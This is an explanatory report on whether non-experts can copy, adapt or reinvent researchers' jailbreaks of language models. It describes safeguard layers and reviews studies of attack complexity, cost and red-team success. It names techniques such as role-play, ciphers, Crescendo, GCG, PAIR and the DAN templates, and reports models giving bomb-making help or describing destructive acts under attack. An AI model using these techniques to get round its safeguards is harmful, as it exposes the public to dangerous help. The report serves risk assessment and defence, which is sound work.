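# Can laypeople replicate the jailbreaks that researchers devise, and what does the answer mean for judging risk?

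## What would it mean for a layperson to replicate a researcher's jailbreak?

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. The word applies mostly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Security researchers look for jailbreaks so that developers can block them, but hobbyists and criminals look for them too. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute says that for each system its testers have tried, they have found a jailbreak that works across a range of malicious requests. It is much less clear how well people without the testers' skill can jailbreak these systems.

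### What a jailbreak has to get past

A language model learns from an enormous body of text, and some of what it learns, in chemistry or programming for instance, can be used to cause harm. Developers then train the model further to be both helpful and harmless. These aims conflict when somebody asks for help with a weapon, so refusal training teaches the model to decline such requests. The knowledge stays in the model, which is why jailbreaks work. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) calls withholding knowledge in this way "gating" a capability. It contrasts gating with "shaping", where the developer keeps dangerous material out of the training data or tries to erase it from the model afterwards, and it describes current erasure methods as fragile. According to the AI Security Institute, the most common safeguards are refusal training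 and monitoring, both of which are forms of gating.

A safeguard is any measure, such as refusal training, that stops a deployed model from giving harmful help. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer with a set of safeguards that they expect leading companies to use. An input classifier, a separate AI model trained to spot harmful content, checks each request, and an output classifier checks the answer. Both log what they block. A user who keeps sending suspicious requests gets a suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in egregious cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. Identity checks make it hard to come back under a new account. The developer also pays for reports of new jailbreaks. Every 24 hours, it retrains the model and the classifiers on the jailbreaks that have surfaced, which is called patching.

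The classifiers can provide much of a model's protection against jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from the developer Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built an output classifier that rescores the answer at each token (a word or piece of a word) and can cut it off midway. In an automated test that included new kinds of attack, a Claude model with classifiers refused more than 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent without them. Attackers later found ways to make the model disguise its answers so that they looked innocent when read without the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded with a classifier that judges the answer together with the request.

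A jailbreak that gets past one safeguard leaves the others in place. When a researcher claimed in June 2026 to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, a company spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the method only got the model to continue despite its refusals, and that the classifiers, which run separately, were still in force. Anthropic has a stake in calling few things jailbreaks, but the technical point still holds. A screenshot of a misbehaving chatbot doesn't prove that every safeguard has failed.

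All of these layers assume that the developer runs the model on its own machines. Anyone can download the internal parameters of an open-weight model. The AI Security Institute notes that basic techniques can then cheaply remove the refusal training, that users can switch off the additional filters, and that the developer can no longer patch anything.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreak methods fall into a few broad classes, which Kumari describes in *Explained*, a newspaper guide for lay readers. Some present the request as role-play. Others disguise its intent with codes, odd spellings or translation, or approach the goal gradually over several exchanges. Still others fill the conversation with invented examples of an assistant complying, or append specially crafted strings of characters to the request.

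How much a jailbreak unlocks matters more than its class. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) roughly sorts jailbreaks by this measure. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifiers block only as a precaution, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic published this after a dispute in which the distinction mattered. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government placed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested weaker models, found that they could do the same, and classed the bypass as minor. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that verdict, though the government did lift the controls at the end of June.

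Universal jailbreaks matter most for people without expertise. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out highly detailed, specific information. They reason that a non-expert who wants to carry out a complex scientific process has many questions, so an attack that answers only one is of little use. Non-experts usually cannot check the answers, so the answers have to be reliable. They also need specific detail, because general knowledge is not enough to complete a technical procedure.

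Clymer and colleagues also require that a universal jailbreak take little effort to use. They define it as a function, either automatic or trivial for a human to execute, that turns any question into an input the model answers as if it had no safeguards. An attack that needs an afternoon of skilled prompting for every question could still meet Sharma and colleagues' definition, but few laypeople could use it. The relevant sense for laypeople is therefore the stricter one, in which a single method works on nearly any harmful question and is trivial to apply once known.

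### Two kinds of expertise

"Layperson" can mean someone unskilled in attacking models or someone unskilled in the harmful field, such as virology or breaking into computer networks. Skill in attacking models means knowing how models and their filters respond to wording, disguise and persistence. A person can have either skill without the other. A working virologist may never have tried to get around a filter, and a practised jailbreaker may be unable to tell a sound laboratory protocol from an invented one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and design explosive devices. Those members presumably have some practical experience of weapons but need to be taught jailbreaking.

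Writers on misuse sometimes differ on who counts as a layperson or novice. Clymer and colleagues define a "novice" as someone with little or no experience in the field of harm and less than $30,000 to spend, but they set no condition on skill with AI models. In the rest of this report, a layperson is someone with no special skill in attacking models, whatever they know about chemistry or computer networks.

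Anthropic separates the two kinds of expertise in an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreaks, which it published after the Fable 5 dispute. One of the scale's four axes, "capability gain", concerns expertise in the field, which for this scale is cyberattack. Another, "ease of weaponization", concerns expertise with language models. "A finding can be high on one axis and low on the other," the company writes. For example, an attack that anyone can paste into a chat window takes no skill with models. But if it produces a long list of supposed software flaws, most of them false, it takes a security specialist to find the real ones, so Anthropic would lower its rating for capability gain. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has since released a first version of a common framework, according to Kumari.

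### Discovery cost and reuse cost

The discovery requirements of a working jailbreak are the skill, time, money and access needed to find it, and its reuse requirements are how much of each is needed to apply it once someone else has found it.

The AI Security Institute's testing illustrates the gap between reusing a jailbreak and discovering one. On one system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a flaw that was already public. On another, released six months later, the expert needed more than seven hours to devise a new universal jailbreak. The figures come from different systems, so they don't compare reuse and discovery of the same attack, but the first is close to a pure reuse time and the second is a discovery time. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. That expectation is about discovery, and testing whether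 a novice could use a finished attack would require a different experiment.

Discovery can take much longer than seven hours. Cunningham and colleagues paid a red team, people who attack a system to expose its weaknesses before others exploit them, to look for attacks that would make a guarded model answer all eight questions in a set about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The answers had to contain at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. The participants found four such attacks against an older set of classifiers, after 27 hours on average by their own reports. They found one against a newer design, which took 100 hours. These figures cover only successful searches, so they probably understate the time a typical participant would have needed. The participants found none against a third, cheaper design, but expert attackers outside the programme succeeded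 with substantial effort and automated tools.

Cost is another measure, and a less reassuring one. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests safeguards, reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. But a few days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, mentioned a universal jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, so withstanding that test does not mean a model can withstand every jailbreak.

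The effort needed to reuse a jailbreak also varies. Anyone can paste a fixed text, but an attack such as Crescendo, which Microsoft described in 2024, leads the model towards forbidden content through a series of harmless-looking questions, and the user has to choose each question based on the last answer. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak scores high for ease of weaponization if a single prompt works on the first or second try, and low if it needs skilled prompting and many retries.

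On the scale's fourth axis, "discoverability", Anthropic rates how easily an attacker can obtain the technique by any route. This is different from how much work it took to discover the technique. A method that took specialists months to find scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but gets the full score once somebody posts it online. The work of discovering it hasn't changed, but everyone after the specialists only has to reuse it.

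### Copying, adapting and reinventing

Software security has had this split for decades. Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging component, became public in December 2021. Finding a flaw of that kind requires the ability to read unfamiliar code and see how it might fail. Running a published exploit against a practice machine takes a download and some instructions. Altering the exploit to work on a practice machine with a slightly different configuration takes a level of skill between the two.

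A layperson could replicate a researcher's jailbreak in the same three ways:

- **Copying** means taking a finished prompt or tool and changing only the question. The layperson pays the reuse cost, which may include a purchase price. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer goes as far as buying jailbreaks on black markets when they become cheap enough for a novice to afford.
- **Adapting** means changing the attack after it stops working until it works again. That normally takes some grasp of why it worked in the first place.
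- **Reinventing** means arriving at the method unaided, at the full cost of discovery.

Evidence about one of these abilities is weak evidence about the others. A person who pastes a prompt from a forum has shown that they can copy a jailbreak, but they may not know what to do when the developer patches it a week later. Likewise, failing to invent an attack in an afternoon doesn't show that someone couldn't use an existing one.

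Safeguards also affect copiers and adapters differently. Patching is aimed at copiers. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the specific technique in over 99 percent of cases. Whether an adapter can get around such a fix depends on how broadly the fix generalises, and Clymer and colleagues suggest testing this by editing a known jailbreak into several variants for red-team members to try. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that some defensive methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Where those methods work, lightly rewording a copied prompt will not get it through. Bans and identity checks apply to the account and the person behind it, so even a perfect copy of an expert's prompt won't protect a user from them if other requests have already drawn attention.

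The software comparison fails when it comes to how fixes reach users. A software patch protects only the machines whose owners install it, so an old exploit can keep working on unpatched machines for years. A developer that hosts its own AI model can change it for every user at once. Open-weight models are the exception, since nobody can recall the copies already in circulation.

### The open question

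In July 2025, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian reported in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* that, across more than two million conversations, ordinary users' attacks were hardly more complex than normal talk with a chatbot. They wrote that it remained to be seen whether researchers could exceed this apparent limit on complexity with "more sophisticated jailbreaks that laypeople replicate", and they called the present balance fragile.

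Copying a researcher's jailbreak would be enough for a layperson to replicate it. Attack complexity here is a property of the text that the attacker sends, and a long, intricate text can be as easy to paste as a short one. A complex attack may therefore be hard to discover but trivial to reuse. An expert attack can also be dangerous without exceeding the complexity ceiling. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Combining the techniques took skill, but a layperson who received the finished combination would not need that skill.

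If laypeople must find jailbreaks for themselves, they will need roughly as many hours as experts do, or more, and strong safeguards can be treated in a formal risk model as a delay that discourages most would-be attackers. But if they can copy a jailbreak that an expert has found, it can save time and effort for everyone who gets it until the developer patches the flaw, and an estimate based on expert hours will underestimate the risk.

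## How complex are the attacks that ordinary users write?

Researchers who study the complexity of jailbreaks usually measure the text that the attacker sends. Almost anyone can get dangerous information from a model that gives it out after a short, obvious request, but fewer people will manage if it takes a long and peculiar one. *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo, 2024) turned this idea into a set of measures. Cebrian then worked with Creo and Castro Fernandez on their study of two million conversations, in which they claim that the complexity of ordinary users' attacks has an upper limit. Whether that claim holds depends partly on what such measures can detect.

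### Length and complexity

The simpler measure is conversational length, the total length of everything the user types, not counting the model's replies. A user who asks for the capital of France and then for its population types 53 characters, or 424 bits at eight bits per character.

Conversational complexity is the Kolmogorov complexity of the user's messages, which is the length of the shortest computer program that prints them. A thousand copies of the letter A have very low complexity because a one-line program can print them, whereas a thousand random letters usually need a program about as long as the text. Burden and colleagues score each message given the conversation up to that point, so a follow-up question that picks up on the last reply adds little. They also define complexity relative to the user, because what counts as simple depends on what a person already knows.

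No procedure can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every text, so Burden and colleagues estimate it with a language model, which assigns a probability to each possible next token. Each of the user's tokens adds −log₂ *p* bits to the score, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to that token. A token with a probability of one half adds one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds ten. Odd phrasing therefore scores higher than predictable phrasing.

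Each measure also has a minimum, which is the shortest or simplest set of user messages that gets a particular output from a particular model. Burden and colleagues base a risk formula on the minimum rather than the average because an attacker needs only one conversation that works. Nobody can search every possible conversation, so they use the lowest value in their dataset, though a simpler attack may exist that nobody in the dataset tried.

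To illustrate the measures, the paper compares three conversations that all end with the model explaining how to make a bomb. In the first, the user presents the request as a scene from a film. In the second, the user sends a short string that looks like gibberish. In the third, the user claims to be in danger and then asks directly. The complexity estimates below come from LLaMA-2, an open-weight model from Meta.

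| Conversation | Length in bytes | Raw length in bits | Estimated complexity in bits | Estimated bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film scene | 278 | 2,224 | 352 | 1.3 |
| Gibberish-like string | 16 | 128 | 134 | 8.4 |
| Plea for help | 63 | 504 | 115 | 1.8 |

The paper's caption gives the raw lengths in bytes, but the figures must be bits. The user's side of the last conversation is 63 characters long, which is 504 bits at eight bits per character.

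The plea for help has the lowest complexity, and it worries Burden and colleagues most because somebody could think of it with almost no effort. The film scene has the highest complexity because it is long, even though its wording is quite predictable. The string is so unpredictable to LLaMA-2 that its estimated complexity exceeds its raw length. Estimates from two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, rank the three conversations in the same order.

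That order is a slight problem for the measure. Burden and colleagues say that a typical user couldn't easily produce the string without specialised knowledge or tools, yet it scores only slightly above the plea and far below the film scene. The film scene scores high because the estimate covers its exact words. Many other film scenes would presumably have worked just as well, and a user writing one needs the idea rather than those particular 278 characters.

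Burden and colleagues also scored a real conversation message by message. In February 2023, the journalist Kevin Roose talked at length with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which eventually declared its love for him and described destructive acts. His early factual questions scored low. The score jumped when he raised the idea of a "shadow self", and again when he encouraged the chatbot to imagine what that self might do.

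They then analyzed about 40,000 conversations in which red teamers had tried to draw harmful output from four kinds of language model. The most harmful fifth of conversations were somewhat longer and more complex than the most harmless fifth and had a longer tail of extreme cases, but the two groups overlapped a lot. Length and complexity had a correlation of 0.949, so in this dataset the complexity score adds little information beyond the character count.

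Safety training weakened the link between these scores and harm. Burden and colleagues trained a program to predict from length and complexity alone whether a conversation was harmful. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.818 for a model without safety training but only 0.622 for a model trained with human feedback. The complexity of the simplest harmful conversation also rose, from 43.7 bits on the first model to 56.8 bits on the second. That 13.1-bit difference means the user's text was roughly 9,000 times less probable, which suggests that training made the easiest route to harmful output harder to find by accident. But both conversations were blunt requests for sexual material that the model answered, so we can infer little from them about the simplest way to get help with a weapon.

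### Two million conversations

Creo and colleagues pooled 2,224,629 conversations from six public datasets. Nearly nine in ten came from two of them, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. LMSYS-Chat-1M is a collection of a million chats with various models. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered WildChat by offering free, anonymous access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to the release of their transcripts. A smaller set came from the volunteer project OpenAssistant. The remaining three were meant to represent more advanced users: ShareGPT, a site where people posted their ChatGPT conversations, and two red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON, in 2023 and 2024.

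Nobody had labelled the jailbreaks in these conversations, so Creo and colleagues used toxic language as a proxy. They scored most of the datasets with Detoxify, a program that rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1, and used existing scores from OpenAI for LMSYS-Chat-1M. They set the toxicity threshold at 0.5 and counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the assistant's text were toxic, as a failed jailbreak if only the user's was, and as normal otherwise. This produced 36,288 successful jailbreaks, 73,941 failed ones and 2,114,400 normal conversations.

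They then sampled up to 10,000 conversations of each type from each dataset. Several datasets didn't have that many toxic conversations, so the final sample was 103,981 rather than the intended 180,000. This method gave the small DEF CON datasets far more weight than their share of the total.

They computed twelve measures of complexity for every message in the sample, including length and readability. The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, so it falls when a writer repeats words. Compression with LZW, a standard method, measures how much redundancy a text contains. Other measures cover how far word frequencies depart from the usual pattern in natural language, how many people and things a reader has to keep in mind, and how well one message follows from another. The measure closest to Burden and colleagues' is how improbable the text is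 according to a small language model, Gemma-3-1B.

In a sample this large, even trivial differences are statistically significant, so Creo and colleagues judged the size of each difference by Cliff's delta. This is the probability that a randomly chosen message from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen message from the other, minus the probability that it scores lower. It ranges from −1 to 1, and at 0 neither group tends to score higher. Creo and colleagues treated values between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible.

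Comparing three pairs of groups on twelve measures gave 36 comparisons, with a mean delta of 0.016. Only three deltas exceeded 0.15 in magnitude, all between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations. The messages in successful jailbreaks were longer (0.20), had a less varied vocabulary (−0.18) and were more repetitive by the LZW measure (−0.16). Leaving ties aside, a delta of 0.20 means that the jailbreak message is longer in 60 of 100 random pairs. Length may explain all three differences, since longer texts tend to repeat more words.

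The mean delta understates the differences because positive and negative deltas cancel out. The standard deviation is a better guide, and at 0.085 it is still small. By these measures, the messages in toxic conversations look much like other users' messages.

This may be consistent with the longer and more complex harmful conversations in the red-team data, because Burden and colleagues added up the score over a whole conversation, while Creo and colleagues measured one message at a time. A gradual attack such as Crescendo, which is made of many ordinary messages, will score high on the first method and look normal on the second.

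Creo and colleagues also compared the datasets to see whether people at a hacker conference wrote more complex messages than the general public. In 94 percent of comparisons, the difference was negligible or small. The largest differences were between the two DEF CON events, with a delta of −0.45 for conversation length and 0.39 for LZW compression. These comparisons are weak evidence about experts, though. When Creo and colleagues read a sample from the DEF CON and ShareGPT datasets, they found that in most of the conversations people were asking general knowledge questions or trying out the system, not attempting jailbreaks. The DEF CON data could also include people who had never attacked a model before.

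WildChat was the only dataset with enough dated conversations to show a trend. The toxicity and complexity of users' messages stayed roughly level from April 2023 to the spring of 2024. The toxicity of the replies fell in June 2023, with a delta of −0.217, and mostly stayed down. Zhao and colleagues saw the same fall and attributed it mainly to a model update that OpenAI released on 27 June. At about the same time, however, they suspended their GPT-4 service for budgetary reasons, and it had no traffic from July to October. Some of the lasting fall may therefore be due to the change in which model was answering.

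### Is there a ceiling?

The best evidence for a ceiling on complexity comes from the months after that fall, when toxic requests were getting fewer toxic replies but users didn't write more complex messages. Creo and colleagues conclude that users are "stuck" at a certain level, perhaps because of the limits of human language and thought.

Users may also have had little reason to try harder. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least weekly. Over a quarter said they had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused. Entertainment, curiosity about the chatbot's limits and the wish for a particular piece of information were about equally common motives. Someone playing with a free chatbot can give up or go elsewhere when it refuses, and the complexity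 of attacks in the logs would then stay stable even if that person could have written far more elaborate ones.

People who took jailbreaking more seriously seem to have made their attacks more complex over time. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. These prompts averaged 555 tokens, one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts from the same sources, and they grew longer over the year. Their length peaked in June, September and November, when OpenAI released models with stronger safeguards. One family of prompts, which simply cast ChatGPT as a character without rules, averaged 426 tokens, while another, which combined several techniques, averaged 934.

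Most of the people who posted these prompts were probably not professionals. Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 79 percent did so only once, which Shen and colleagues take as a sign that they were amateurs. This largely amateur group wrote longer attacks as the defences improved. Length is a crude measure of complexity, and people who post jailbreaks are keener than most users, but the trend is still hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on how complex amateurs' attacks can be.

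A bigger problem with using toxic language to find jailbreaks is that it can misclassify users. It puts a user who politely asks for help with malware in the normal group and counts one who swears at the chatbot over a homework question as a failed jailbreaker. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), a study of programming conversations from WildChat, lists refusals of requests to write malicious software, harvest passwords and disable security checks, all of which can be made without rude language. One respondent to Grosse and Ebert's survey had been trying to write a gory scene for a book, and another insisted that the chatbot had misunderstood an innocent request.

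Most people in the toxic group were after something else. According to OpenAI's moderation tool, 88.5 percent of the toxic user messages in WildChat were sexual. When Zhao and colleagues ran both that tool and Detoxify over the user messages, 10.5 percent were flagged by at least one tool, but only 3.7 percent by both. They checked by hand the messages that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic, so each tool misses many toxic messages.

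Toxicity scores are also likely to miss the most elaborate attacks. Of the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), most came from experienced red-teamers, and 19 use ciphers to disguise both the request and the answer. A program that looks for offensive language will probably find none in an encoded message, so the conversation will count as normal. If ordinary users had sent attacks like these, Creo and colleagues' method would have excluded many of them from the jailbreak group before measuring its complexity.

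Another weakness of the WildChat data is its age. Zhao and colleagues collected the conversations between April 2023 and May 2024, and three-quarters of them were with versions of GPT-3.5. Simple attacks often worked on those models. Of the seven jailbreak prompts that Zhao and colleagues found most often, five got a toxic reply more than 60 percent of the time. A user who succeeds that often with role-play doesn't need anything more complicated. These conversations don't show whether the same user could write a more complex attack against the layered safeguards of 2026.

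Attacks can change even when their complexity stays stable. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks from early 2023 and tested it on later ones. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 percent to 5.5 percent over nine months, evidently because people were changing their prompts in ways that made them harder to detect.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of Creo and colleagues' study, and one would be difficult to do with newer data. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the more recent WildChat-4.8M release has toxic prompts removed, so it can't be sorted by toxicity. It probably still contains some harmful requests, since Beam and two other open-weight models refused 2.3 to 4.3 percent of 100,000 prompts sampled from it. Some refusals were surely overcautious, but others may have been responses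 to the polite, dangerous requests that a toxicity filter lets through.

A small experiment shows more directly what people write when they are definitely attacking. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) asked 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome to attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model, in two-hour sessions. The students produced 1,364 conversations, averaging about three adversarial prompts each. The researchers used these attempts to refine a catalogue of techniques, which includes some very basic ones, such as repeating the request or typing it in capitals. But the students were on an AI and robotics course and were attacking a weak model, so their attacks don't show how complex a layperson's would become against a more resistant one.

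Creo and colleagues' remaining argument for a ceiling is statistical. Some quantities, such as city populations, roughly follow a power law, under which extreme values are rare but much more common than in a bell curve. If jailbreak complexity followed one, a few attacks would be enormously more complex than the rest. Creo and colleagues tested the twelve measures in each of the three groups, found no power law in any of the 36 cases, and inferred that complexity is bounded.

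That inference doesn't hold. They compared the power law with the exponential and lognormal distributions, which make extreme values less common but have no upper limit. A lognormal distribution of complexity would still allow an occasional attack far more complex than any in the sample.

The test is also questionable. It compares how well two distributions fit the data, and a p-value above 0.05 normally means that the comparison was inconclusive. Creo and colleagues said a measure followed a power law if the p-value was above 0.05 against both alternatives. Under that rule, a measure would not count as following a power law even if a power law clearly fitted better than both alternatives. Their result shows that at least one comparison was conclusive in each of the 36 cases, but not which distribution fitted better. Burden and colleagues found tails resembling a power law in the red-team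 data, but cautioned that the data covered too narrow a range to be sure.

Even a perfect measure of an attack's text would not capture the work of finding it, just as a safe's combination may be only six digits long and still take days to discover. Kolmogorov complexity depends by definition on the length of the shortest program that produces the text, not on how long anyone needed to find that text. An attack with a low complexity score may therefore have been hard to find. The logs do not record this work either, because they contain only the messages that people sent, not the drafts they threw away or the hours they spent reading about other people's methods.

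### What a pasted prompt costs

Zhao and colleagues found that many of the jailbreaks in WildChat were exact copies of prompts circulating online. The seven most common appear 9,845 times in total. The best known, Do Anything Now, came from 531 users and drew a toxic reply in 16 percent of cases. A less popular one, JailMommy, came from 45 users and drew a toxic reply in 71 percent.

Neither Creo and colleagues' measures nor Burden and colleagues' estimates distinguish a prompt that the user pasted from one that the user wrote. Burden and colleagues' estimates depend only on what came earlier in the conversation. When someone opens with a prompt copied from a forum, nothing came earlier, so the prompt gets the same score as if the user had written it.

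Neither paper draws out what this means for copying, but the definitions allow a simple argument. The conditional complexity *K*(*x*|*y*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* when it already has *y* to work with. Let *p* be a universal jailbreak prompt and *q* the question that a user wants answered. Somebody who starts from nothing has to produce both, at a cost of roughly

*K*(*p*, *q*) ≈ *K*(*p*) + *K*(*q*|*p*).

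A second user has already read *p* on a forum. That user's cost is

*K*(*p*, *q*|*p*) ≈ *K*(*q*|*p*),

plus a few bits for the instruction to copy *p* and add the question. The term *K*(*p*) has disappeared. The prompt could be ten times as complex and the second user would pay no more for it. What remains is the cost of stating the question, which the user would have had to do anyway.

Burden and colleagues mention estimating a message's conditional complexity by compressing the earlier text alone, compressing it again with the new message added, and taking the difference in size. If the earlier text is a forum post containing the prompt and the new message repeats that prompt, the compression program only has to store a pointer to the first copy, so the difference is tiny however strange the prompt looks.

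The average prompt in Shen and colleagues' collection is 555 tokens long, or about 2,200 characters. Composing one that long would take nearly 3,000 bits at about 1.3 bits per character, the rate measured with LLaMA-2 for the film scene. Picking one of the collection's 1,405 prompts takes about 10.5 bits, because 2 to the power of 10.5 is roughly 1,400.

Once a jailbreak has been written as a template, people can use it without understanding why it works. Piet and colleagues describe a popular jailbreak from 2023 that ends with a placeholder. The user replaces the placeholder with a question and changes nothing else. Some of the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* stack several techniques, but a user can apply any of the 28 with a fixed template. The ciphers also need an encoding step, which a short program can do.

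Creo and colleagues suggest that limits of language and thought hold users back. Those limits could restrict the attacks people write themselves, but they matter little when people paste a prompt that someone else wrote. If a complex expert prompt became popular, the average complexity of users' attacks would rise above the supposed ceiling even if no user had become more skilled. Creo and colleagues evidently have something like this in mind when they warn researchers about publishing new attacks.

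The argument holds only if the second user has found the prompt and the prompt still works, and either condition may take some effort to meet. It also applies best to attacks that somebody can write out in advance. A published description of Crescendo, for example, gives the second user the strategy, but they still have to write most of the conversation.

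## How much skill and effort do researchers' attacks take?

Researchers' attacks vary widely in the skill and equipment they require. Some require a copy of the model and a powerful graphics processor, while others require only a chat window and someone who is good at persuading a model. An attack may produce a line of text that anybody can paste, or a transcript that only a skilled person could have produced. The main classes are strings found by numerical optimisation, prompts found by automated search, and long conversations led by a skilled person.

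### What each class demands

The best-known optimisation attack is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. A program attaches a string of characters to the harmful request and repeatedly changes the string to make a compliant answer more likely. It chooses the changes using the model's gradients, which measure how small changes in the input affect the output. Calculating gradients requires the model's parameters, so GCG runs directly only on open-weight models. It also takes a lot of computing. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran it for 250 rounds with 512 candidates in each, or 128,000 candidate strings for a single request. The attacker has to be able to run research code but needs no skill at persuasion.

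A layperson can paste an optimised string without understanding it. In most tests, however, researchers optimise a new string for each request, and that string may not work for any other. Zou and colleagues, who introduced GCG in 2023, also optimised strings over many requests and several open-weight models at once, and some of these worked on commercial chatbots. Anyone who copied one of those strings didn't have to run the optimisation. But the wording of the strings is so improbable that a simple filter can often detect them. Sharma and colleagues also list GCG among the attacks that their output classifier mitigates, since the classifier reads the model's answer and doesn't depend on recognising the string.

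Programs can also search for prompts written in ordinary language. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 attacks, several of which work this way. GPTFuzz mutates existing jailbreak prompts and keeps the versions that succeed. PAIR has one language model write a prompt, shows it the target's answer and has it try again. Neither needs the target's parameters, so an attacker can use both against a closed model through ordinary queries. That takes some code, an account and usually access to a second model. PAIR can work with few attempts. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, it drew at most nine answers from the target per request, although it used one model to rewrite the prompts and another to judge the results.

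Some of these programs depend on amateurs. According to Chu and colleagues, attacks that work by mutation or random search typically need human-written jailbreaks as a starting point, because there are otherwise too many possible prompts to search. People have posted many suitable ones online. Jailbreaks therefore pass from hobbyists to researchers as well as from researchers to hobbyists.

When researchers publish an automated attack, other people can get both the prompt and the program that found it. The program may stay useful longer, since a patch that blocks the prompt doesn't prevent anyone from searching again. Running published code takes some technical skill, but much less than designing the attack did.

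The easiest attacks in Chu and colleagues' collection are fixed disguises, such as translating the request into Zulu or writing it in Base64, a standard encoding for computer data. The attacker doesn't have to search for a prompt that works and needs only a translation or conversion tool. These disguises can work better on more capable models. Translating into Zulu succeeded for 18 percent of questions on Vicuna, a small open-weight model, and for 76 percent on GPT-4, presumably because Vicuna understood too little Zulu to give a useful answer.

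Jailbreaking a model through a long conversation takes patience, fluent language and judgement, because the attacker has to recognise when an approach is failing and switch to another. It requires no code, computing power or access beyond a chat window. As with Crescendo, someone else who studies the transcript still has to improvise most of their own conversation.

### Skilled people against programs

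In 2024, Li, Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI and the University of California, Berkeley, compared skilled people with six automated attacks, including GCG and PAIR. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, they tested both on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The targets were four versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, each with a different experimental defence.

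Each red-teamer had at most 30 minutes per request and worked through a chat window, with no view of the model's internals. If the first red-teamer got only part of an answer, a second started from scratch. If a reviewer rejected an apparent success, another red-teamer tried. GPT-4o then checked the successes that the reviewers had approved.

| Defence | Requests broken by skilled people | Requests broken by any of six automated attacks | Average minutes per human success |
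|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 13.9 |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 17.3 |
| DeRTa | 87.9% | 68.3% | 12.6 |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | not tested | 16.5 |

The skilled people did better against every defence for which Li and colleagues had both figures, even though the automated figure counts a request as broken if any of the six attacks succeeded. Li and colleagues could not run the automated attacks on Cygnet because it is a closed system. Its developers had reported a 0 percent success rate for automated attacks, but their tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Cygnet had held up better than RR against automated attacks, yet people broke it more often than they broke RR. A defence that stops automated attacks may therefore do little against a person who has half an hour to try.

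But the red-teamers were far from ordinary users. Nearly all had tested at least three leading language models before their release. All were native English speakers with a university degree, and a minority had studied chemistry, biology or cybersecurity at university. They had the same tools as any layperson, so any advantage they had came from practice. Li and colleagues had no group of untrained people to compare them with, so the experiment can't show how much that practice mattered.

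The comparison also favoured the people in some ways. They could hold a conversation, while the automated attacks had to succeed with a single message, and up to three people might work on one request. For such reasons, Li and colleagues caution against comparing the two sets of rates too closely. They also tested the defended models without input or output filters, so the short times in the table are weak evidence of how long it would take to jailbreak commercial products with several layers of safeguards.

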